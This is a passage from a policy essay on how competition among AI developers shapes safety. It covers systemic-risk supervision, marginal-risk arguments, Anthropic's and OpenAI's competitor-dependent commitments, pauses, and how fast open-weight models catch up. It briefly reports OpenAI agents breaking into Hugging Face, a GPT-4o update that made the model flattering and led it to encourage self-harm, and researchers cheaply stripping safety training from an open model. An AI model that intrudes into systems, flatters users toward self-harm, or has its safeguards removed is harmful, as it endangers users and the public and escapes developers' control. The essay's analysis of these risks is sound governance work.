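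The model covers a supplier and its customer, so competing developers may not react in the same way. But it shows that a regulator cannot predict a product's safety from one company's compliance. When both companies faced well-chosen requirements, each could invest in safety knowing that the other had to contribute, and in some versions of the model both also made more money.

Varian's analysis supports a shared minimum standard for a different reason. Under the weakest-link rule, making each party pay for any failure does not generally produce the right amount of care, but a negligence rule can. A court sets a level of due care and holds liable only those who fall below it. To set that level, someone would need to know enough about all the developers.

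### Supervising banks and supervising the banking system

Banking supervisors have dealt with a similar argument for decades. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) describes the view that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, thought this standard was both too strict and too lax.

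It was too demanding because the occasional failure of a bank is not a disaster, and preventing every failure would protect badly run banks. It was also insufficient, because sensible decisions by individual banks can cause damage when every bank makes them. In a recession, a cautious bank lends less. If every bank does this, the economy shrinks further, more borrowers fail to repay, and the banks end up worse off.

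Microprudential supervision aims to keep individual banks sound, while macroprudential supervision aims to limit damage to the economy from trouble across the financial system. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) explains how each approach sets requirements for banks. A microprudential supervisor bases each bank's requirements on that bank's own risk and ignores whether several banks might fail together. A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss the whole system can bear, then sets each bank's requirements according to how much it adds to the system's risk. In the AI example, this would mean choosing a combined limit of 1%, then setting a limit of 0.2% for each of the five developers.

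Mehta places most current AI governance on the microprudential side, including companies' safety frameworks and tests of individual models. The wording of legislation can obscure this. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the EU AI Act refers to "systemic risk" but sometimes attributes it only to the capabilities of particular frontier models.

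To bring in the macroprudential side, Mehta adapts parts of Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. One proposed measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do if a company were using it internally:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many systems and users it can reach. Both A and R range from 0 to 1. A model with 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.2 would score 10²⁵. Regulators could combine the scores across companies and require stronger safeguards when the total rose quickly.

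A and R are measured relative to the industry's most independent and most widely used systems. If a competitor released a much more independent agent, an unchanged model's A would fall even though the model would be no safer. Mehta regards this adjustment to the frontier as an advantage, but it could mislead anyone who used the score to judge whether a particular model had become less dangerous.

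Mehta sets out several other limits of the comparison with banking. Auditors can check a bank's accounts because its assets must balance its debts and capital, but there is no such balance for AI capability. Investors constantly reassess a bank's risk, but there is no similar market signal for AI developers. AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last for years. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic, but no institution has an equivalent way to stop a harmful model that has already spread. Ratios and risk categories could therefore make AI oversight look more precise than it is. Mehta proposes testing the measures in a pilot before relying on them.

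Borio argues that sound banks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound financial system. Safe developers likewise don't guarantee a safe AI market, but whether a safe market requires every developer to be safe depends on the harm. Society can tolerate some failures that lead to spam, just as it can tolerate the failure of a small bank. If one failure could cause a catastrophe, every capable developer has to be safe, and supervisors would have less room for error than in banking.

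Shared exposure is the strongest part of the comparison. Crockett observed that financial crises usually begin when many institutions face the same risk, and less often when one failed bank brings down others. AI developers can also face the same risk, through a shared cloud provider or a vulnerable piece of software, even if they don't owe each other money. But this kind of supervision took a long time to develop even in banking. Six years after the 2008 crisis, Borio (2014), in *Macroprudential frameworks*, still described its measures as very much a work in progress.

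### When the weakest provider matters less

A careless company's model is of little use to a misuser if it isn't capable of the task. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, and Bengio and colleagues focus their report on those risks for the same reason. In the example with five providers, if the fifth company's model isn't capable enough, the misuser's chance of success falls from 52% to 3.9%. If the four careful companies then halve their failure rates, that chance also falls by about half, to 2%.

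This is a good reason to concentrate on the leading developers when a capability is new. The reason weakens as others catch up, and the best open-weight models now do so within months. It also does not apply to harms such as phishing, which do not require the most capable model. An overseer would need to know how much capability each kind of harm requires and which companies' models have reached that level.

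Another objection is that defenders can use the same models as attackers. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker break in or help the owner fix them first. Narayanan and Kapoor report that cybersecurity researchers have generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive capabilities than for only attackers to have them. If that is right, withdrawing a capable model from the market could make people less safe.

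In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its gain, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. AI that halved both sides' costs would not change which side's is lower relative to its gain, so giving everyone the same tool does not by itself favour defence. The tool would favour defenders if they could use it more effectively, for instance because they can test their own software before release.

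The balance between attackers and defenders may also differ between ordinary attacks and catastrophes. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, attackers have the advantage in the most severe, system-wide events, and their advantage grows as AI agents improve on both sides. Monitoring cannot offset this advantage because the model assumes that the worst events are irreversible. The result depends on that assumption, so it is less relevant to attacks a company can recover from.

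Finally, a market with many developers may be safer than one in which everybody depends on the same system. With five independent developers and a 1% chance of failure at each, the chance that all five fail at once is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same flawed component, that chance could be as high as 1%. Diversity helps a hospital or a bank that needs at least one AI service to keep working. It helps much less against a harm that requires only one failure, because more independent developers mean more chances for something to go wrong.

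Open-weight models add to this diversity, although their developers cannot monitor how other people use downloaded copies. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety difference between open and closed models might be small, and they want researchers to compare the two for each kind of misuse. In 2024, they and other researchers found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. The result for software flaws needs new evidence because models have since become much better at finding them.

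## Marginal risk and promises that depend on competitors

Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers measured marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, when they compared open and closed models in 2024. Absolute risk is the risk one developer's model poses by itself, and total risk is the risk from all developers together. Some companies now consider marginal risk when deciding how much protection their own models need, so their promises partly depend on how careful their competitors are.

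### One group of attackers, three kinds of risk

Suppose 100 criminals want an AI model to help them break into hospital computers. Model A would help 40 of them, and model B would help 50, including 35 whom model A would also help.

| Kind of risk | What it counts | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk of model A | Everyone model A would help | 40 |
| Absolute risk of model B | Everyone model B would help | 50 |
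| Marginal risk of model A | Those who could get help only from model A | 5 |
| Marginal risk of model B | Those who could get help only from model B | 15 |
| Total risk | Everyone who could get help from at least one model | 55 |

The two marginal figures add up to only 20, because neither includes the 35 criminals who could use either model. Each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not stop those 35; withdrawing both models would. Marginal risk measures what one company can change by acting alone, so it understates what the two companies could achieve together, or what a government could achieve with a rule covering both.

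Marginal risk also depends on who releases first. Releasing model B adds 15 criminals to the total if model A is already available, and 50 if it is not. A developer can therefore lower its marginal risk by waiting for a careless competitor to release first, without improving any safeguard.

The 2024 study used marginal risk to test claims about the dangers of open models. Marginal risk here meant the danger that open models added beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already posed. This was a sensible test, since restricting open models would achieve little if criminals could get the same help elsewhere. Developers now also use marginal risk to decide whether they can release a model or relax a safeguard when competitors already pose a similar risk.

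### How small increases become large ones

A limit on marginal risk can allow total risk to grow without end. Suppose a rule lets any company release a model that adds no more than 10% to the risk at the time of release. If the starting risk is 100 and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. The alternative in the table is a fixed limit, under which all releases together may add no more than 10% to the starting risk.

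| Releases | Risk if each may add 10% to the current level | Risk if all together may add 10% to the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 110 |
| 20 | 673 | 110 |

Ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though every company obeys the rule. If five companies take turns, each makes only two of the releases and can point to two modest increases in risk. At one release a month, the risk more than triples within a year.

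This works like a ratchet, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Total risk could still fall if companies retired old models or defenders fixed the flaws attackers exploit. But companies cannot retire an open-weight model once other people have copies, and the rule does not require anyone to improve defences.

A fixed baseline prevents part of this drift, because a competitor's latest release can't make a dangerous model look ordinary by comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model helps novices create biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons works similarly, and gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

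These fixed dates help a company decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the company must then decide how much risk to accept, and it can again compare itself with competitors when doing so.

### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless protective measures kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause even if no other developer did.

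The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic’s capability thresholds without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to act.

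Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a collective action problem, in which people acting separately cannot get a result they could get together. If one careful company pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

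Anthropic also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped for. The models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory studies finished. Meanwhile, the US federal government had done little about AI safety. Some of the protections the old policy seemed to call for were also beyond what any one company could achieve. The research institute RAND had concluded that its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, was not currently possible to meet.

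Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also defends it on the grounds of incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop work if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so it had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without automatically halting development.

This should make honest reporting easier, but it also makes an alarming report easier to ignore. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted other people to act. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. They were less troubled than some other critics because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

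Anthropic's own plans differ most clearly from its recommendations for the industry when a model could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central records of all its critical development work and test Claude's behaviour systematically. It recommends that the industry do much more, including making a strong argument that the model would not make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument would probably require RAND's second-highest level of security, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.

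Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future protections, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not reduce the protections already in place, such as its classifiers against biological misuse.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its competitors. It could have set minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither measure would put the company far behind a competitor, so the collective action problem is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

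They also argued that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation did not look likely. Anthropic has since done more of what they asked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of development.

On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Anthropic's new risk reports and published safety goals.

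### What Anthropic must do when it relies on marginal risk

Version 3.4 still allows Anthropic to justify a model by pointing to its competitors, under certain conditions. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

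If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

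These rules should make it harder for Anthropic to hide a serious risk behind a small marginal one, but they do not limit how large either can be. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those systems may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but a government could regulate all of them. In the hospital example, each developer would treat the 35 shared criminals as a risk unavoidably posed by the others.

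### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates an obligation for Anthropic. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
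|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can |
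| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race that includes one careless company. The first would not apply because Anthropic would not have a clear lead. The careless company would keep the second from applying, even if every other company were careful. This is the situation in the collective action argument, and it is likely, since Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

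Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it added a statement saying so in April 2026. The current version says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. That leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement when it would be under heavy commercial pressure.

The first two promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable". In July, Anthropic specified that a model would not meet the definition's criterion of faster progress if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace steady or slowing. AI could therefore do much of the work of improving AI without triggering those promises, unless a model could also replace the company's researchers.

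Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It would need to know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are and how well those companies protect them. Competitors have good reasons to keep both secret, so a neutral body that could compare all developers would make these promises easier to apply and harder to evade.

### OpenAI's right to relax its safeguards

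OpenAI adopted a more direct rule in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of a new version of its safety framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Four conditions apply:

- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
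- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In the full text of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also says it will share information to support its claim of stronger protection. It would adjust safeguards only in the area of capability where the other company had fallen short, so another company's poorly safeguarded cyber model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the other company to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

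The conditions do not fully prevent a race to the bottom, because several companies could use a clause like this at once. In the earlier example of four careful companies and one careless one, a misuser who tries all five has a 52% chance of success. If one careful company relaxes its safeguards so that they fail 10% of the time instead of 1%, the chance rises to 56%. That company is still much more protective than the careless one, and it might argue that four percentage points make no meaningful difference. If all four careful companies do the same, the chance rises to 67%.

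OpenAI does not say how large an increase counts as meaningful. It also makes the judgement itself, although it would need to know a good deal about the other company's safeguards. Because OpenAI must announce an adjustment, competitors and regulators should at least learn about it.

Competitors' models can affect OpenAI's decisions even when the company does not invoke the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of the ordinary review, so the four conditions do not apply.

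OpenAI may soon change or drop the clause. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The clause therefore appears to have been in force when OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach Critical.

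OpenAI's policy starts with a requirement that the company can relax, much as Anthropic's did before 2026. Anthropic's policy now starts with a smaller requirement that the company must strengthen in certain situations. Which arrangement is better for the public depends on which company would keep to its rule under pressure, and neither policy gives outsiders the power to enforce it.

### Does pausing alone make the world less safe?

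Both companies' policies are based on the idea that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors show none. Anthropic goes further and argues that the world could become less safe if one company paused alone. For that to happen, competitors would have to continue, and their models would have to be more dangerous than the careful company's. The pause would also have to last long enough for competitors to gain ground, and the careful company would have to lose something important by falling behind. Together, these effects would have to outweigh the risk the company avoids by pausing.

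Competitors probably would continue in many cases. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Two AI companies might each prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would continue for fear that the other would. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a company some way behind might not want a joint pause and might welcome the leader's pause as a chance to catch up.

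OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. By early September, Anthropic had also paused training after incidents of its own, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited an open letter from AI company employees for both pauses. These cases show that a leading company can stop training for a time, but each company had its own emergency, so they are weak evidence that a company would pause just because a competitor had.

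This argument is also in some tension with Amodei's "race to the top". Amodei says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If that influence is strong, at least some companies might follow a pause. He could plausibly reply that a pause would set a company back far more than most of the practices competitors have copied, but then the race to the top works least well for the precautions that set companies back the most.

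The effect of withholding a model also depends on how much safer the careful company is than its competitors. Suppose it withholds a new model, and customers send three million requests a month to a competitor instead. If one request in a million contributed to a fraud at the careful company and four in a million do at the competitor, the switch raises the number of frauds from three a month to twelve. If the rates were equal, the number would not change. A company that justifies a release this way therefore needs good evidence that its safeguards are better than its competitors', and outsiders have found such claims hard to check.

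The length of the pause matters just as much. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, given how close American companies are to one another. He also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week pause could cost Anthropic its lead over an American competitor but would be unlikely to give a Chinese company the lead, while a year-long pause could do both.

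Anthropic's decision to delay its next model has not obviously hurt the company so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term effect, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Still, a company that can delay a release by six weeks without obvious harm cannot easily argue that every delay is ruinous.

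A careful company that fell behind could lose influence, customers and access to the most capable models for its safety research. Amodei thinks a company keeps some influence even when it is not in the lead, so its loss of influence would be partial unless it fell far behind. Safety research that needs the most capable models would suffer sooner.

Whether all this outweighs the benefits of a pause depends on how the careful company would affect its competitors if it didn't pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by doing so itself. If so, a pause would reduce the pressure on other developers. Anthropic's argument includes the ground that competitors gain during a pause, but it should also include how much they speed up when Anthropic does not pause.

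The argument is therefore much stronger against a long, open-ended pause than against a short delay for a specific improvement. It also supports developers acting together. Quartz (2026) reported in June that, in Anthropic's view, a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to check that the others had stopped.

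## How a guarded capability becomes available elsewhere

The effect of a pause or a safeguard depends largely on how soon another company can offer the same capability. Capability diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first reached it to other developers, and eventually to the public. It can happen even if the first developer's safeguards never fail.

### Five routes

A rival can develop the capability independently. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* discusses how a fairly small Z.ai model could match the leading public American models. Its simplest explanation is that Z.ai, which has built GLM models since 2021, is very good at its work.

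A rival can also train its model on the answers of a more capable one, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. It suggests that the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in cyber tests fit the accusation, but those results are thin evidence because a model could be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

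Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the filters and monitoring that surround it. A developer can also choose to release the weights openly, which makes the model available to everyone.

Finally, falling costs bring a capability to people who could not previously afford it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Cyber tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both always solved cost $15.17 each with Opus and $6.12 with GLM, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

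A developer can keep its weights private and make theft and distillation harder, but it cannot stop a rival from making the same discovery or publishing an equivalent model.

### How far open-weight models trail

To estimate the lag, testers usually find the earlier closed model whose score an open-weight model now matches, then count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

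CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

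Estimates differ even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models on a public index of general ability, and CAISI (2026) tested the same model on general and cyber tasks. The table combines their results with AISI's.

| Measurement of GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Closed model with a similar result | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
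| General index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tests, CAISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Cyber ranges, AISI | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model stalls, AISI also cannot tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

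The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. A plausible reason, suggested by Epoch AI, is that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. The longer lag on private tests, along with closed developers' unreleased models, suggests that the true gap is larger than Epoch AI's four-month estimate. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

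The most recent estimates still put the lag at three to seven months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general ability and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On 8 December, AISI reported that the cyber gap had broadly held since July (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

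All these figures are backward-looking. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months is the time since closed models had reached 51. It doesn't measure how long open-weight models would need to reach 60.

### From Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag could not be used to predict whether those models would make similar jumps.

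The more recent Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. Its main safeguard was Anthropic's restriction on who could use it.

The best open-weight models were still well behind in July. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed in all 41 attempts to gain full control of a browser component by exploiting a known flaw, whereas the most capable models succeeded in about 20. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, and only four publicly released models had completed it before.

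Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that it performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest. An equivalent capability therefore became available through another company's service after about four months, and as a download after about five. The download matters more for safeguards, because Moonshot could still have closed accounts or added filters while the model was only a service.

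This comparison covers one kind of skill, and Anthropic had more capable models by December. But CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, shows a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the test at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too. Irregular found that the strongest closed models are still clearly better at carrying out long operations reliably.

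### What a developer loses when it publishes the weights

A developer can monitor use, close accounts, update filters and retire a model only if it hosts the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer loses each of these powers over any copy that someone downloads.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that an update to an open-weight model works only if users choose to install it.

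Users can also change the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing. Even harmless extra training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A test of the original model is therefore poor evidence about altered copies, which may never have been tested.

Misuse has some practical limits. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and altering these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many people also rely on a hosting company instead of running a model themselves, and Casper and colleagues note that ending a hosted service can make a model much less accessible. Neither limit is permanent, because costs fall and one skilled group can share an altered version with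 everyone else.

### What can still be done

Since a developer loses most of its control on release, most of the proposed measures come earlier. Casper and colleagues describe several:

- **Filter the training data.** A model that never learns dangerous biology is harder to misuse than one that has only learned to refuse. One team filtered its data for less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.
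- **Make the model resist tampering.** Researchers can train a model so that removing its safeguards takes more work. Enough extra training can still undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the attempt expensive.
- **Test altered versions before release.** Testers try to strip out the safeguards themselves and then measure what the model can do.
- **Release in stages.** The developer gives limited access first, watches for unexpected uses and can still change its plans.
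- **Trace copies afterwards.** Methods for identifying a model's origin could help researchers follow how it spreads, although they don't stop anyone from using it.

Data filtering has worked well in some biology experiments, but researchers who tried a version of it on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues also doubt how well it can separate the harmful uses of a skill from the beneficial ones. A model that has learned nothing about attacking software would probably be worse at defending it.

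Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did so with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence. Testing during such a delay can reveal a serious problem in time to cancel the release, and the delay gives the partners a short head start. Once the weights are published, the developer has no more control over them than if it had released them immediately.

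Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more cautious capability thresholds for open-weight releases. A closed developer can rely partly on monitoring if its model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but an open-weight developer needs a wider margin of safety before release.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three levels of access, administered by public bodies. Educational models could be fully open, models for research and development would come with more checks as their capability rose, and frontier models would not be downloadable. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that when companies decide how much access to allow, one can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

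### Gains that need no new model

A capability can also spread without anyone releasing a new model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that AI policy pays too little attention to "non-model gains", meaning improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. They describe three main kinds.

| Kind of gain | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | The model uses more computing power while working on a task | A small Qwen model matches OpenAI's larger o3-mini by combining many attempts |
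| Systems gain | Someone adds tools, instructions or surrounding software | Google's Big Sleep gives a model a code browser and a debugger, and finds a previously unknown software flaw |
| Asset gain | Someone gives the model restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government gives a model classified information about software flaws |

Developers try to anticipate such gains when they test a model, but they cannot try every tool and program that customers might later connect to it, and they lack access to most governments' secrets. A rule that requires testing before a model's release, or that applies above a certain amount of training compute, would not by itself apply again when somebody later builds better software around the model.

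The improvement can even come from combining several companies' models. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* describes a service that merged the answers of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The merged answers scored 64.7% at roughly half the cost of Claude Fable 5, which scored 65.3%. Each developer could have tested its own model thoroughly without discovering what the three could do together.

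Extra computing also makes the lag harder to interpret. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. AISI's range results apply to runs of up to 100 million tokens. An attacker willing to pay for longer runs might find an open-weight model less far behind, although extra computing can improve closed models too.

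Some improvements are harder to classify. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. Goemans and colleagues would count much of this as ordinary model improvement, because their definition excludes standard training of this kind. A rule triggered only by a new base model would also miss these gains.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra computing can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains useful, and they note that elaborate software often works best with a strong model. They want to add oversight of the companies involved, the systems people build with models and the cloud services that run them. They also suggest that testers estimate what a person could get a model to do with a given budget and amount of time. This is easier than estimating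 what the model could ever do, though the estimate will need updating as tools improve.

### Is the lag long enough to prepare?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models may be able to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. On this view, one developer's restrictions can be worthwhile even if they only delay the spread of a capability.

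Whether the delay is long enough depends on how long defenders need. Suppose it takes them one month to get access to a guarded model, two months to find and fix a set of flaws, and three months to get the fixes installed. They need six months, so a five-month delay leaves users exposed for a month. If defenders had access from the first day, they would finish just in time. How quickly a company approves defenders for access can therefore matter as much as how long it keeps a capability from everyone else.

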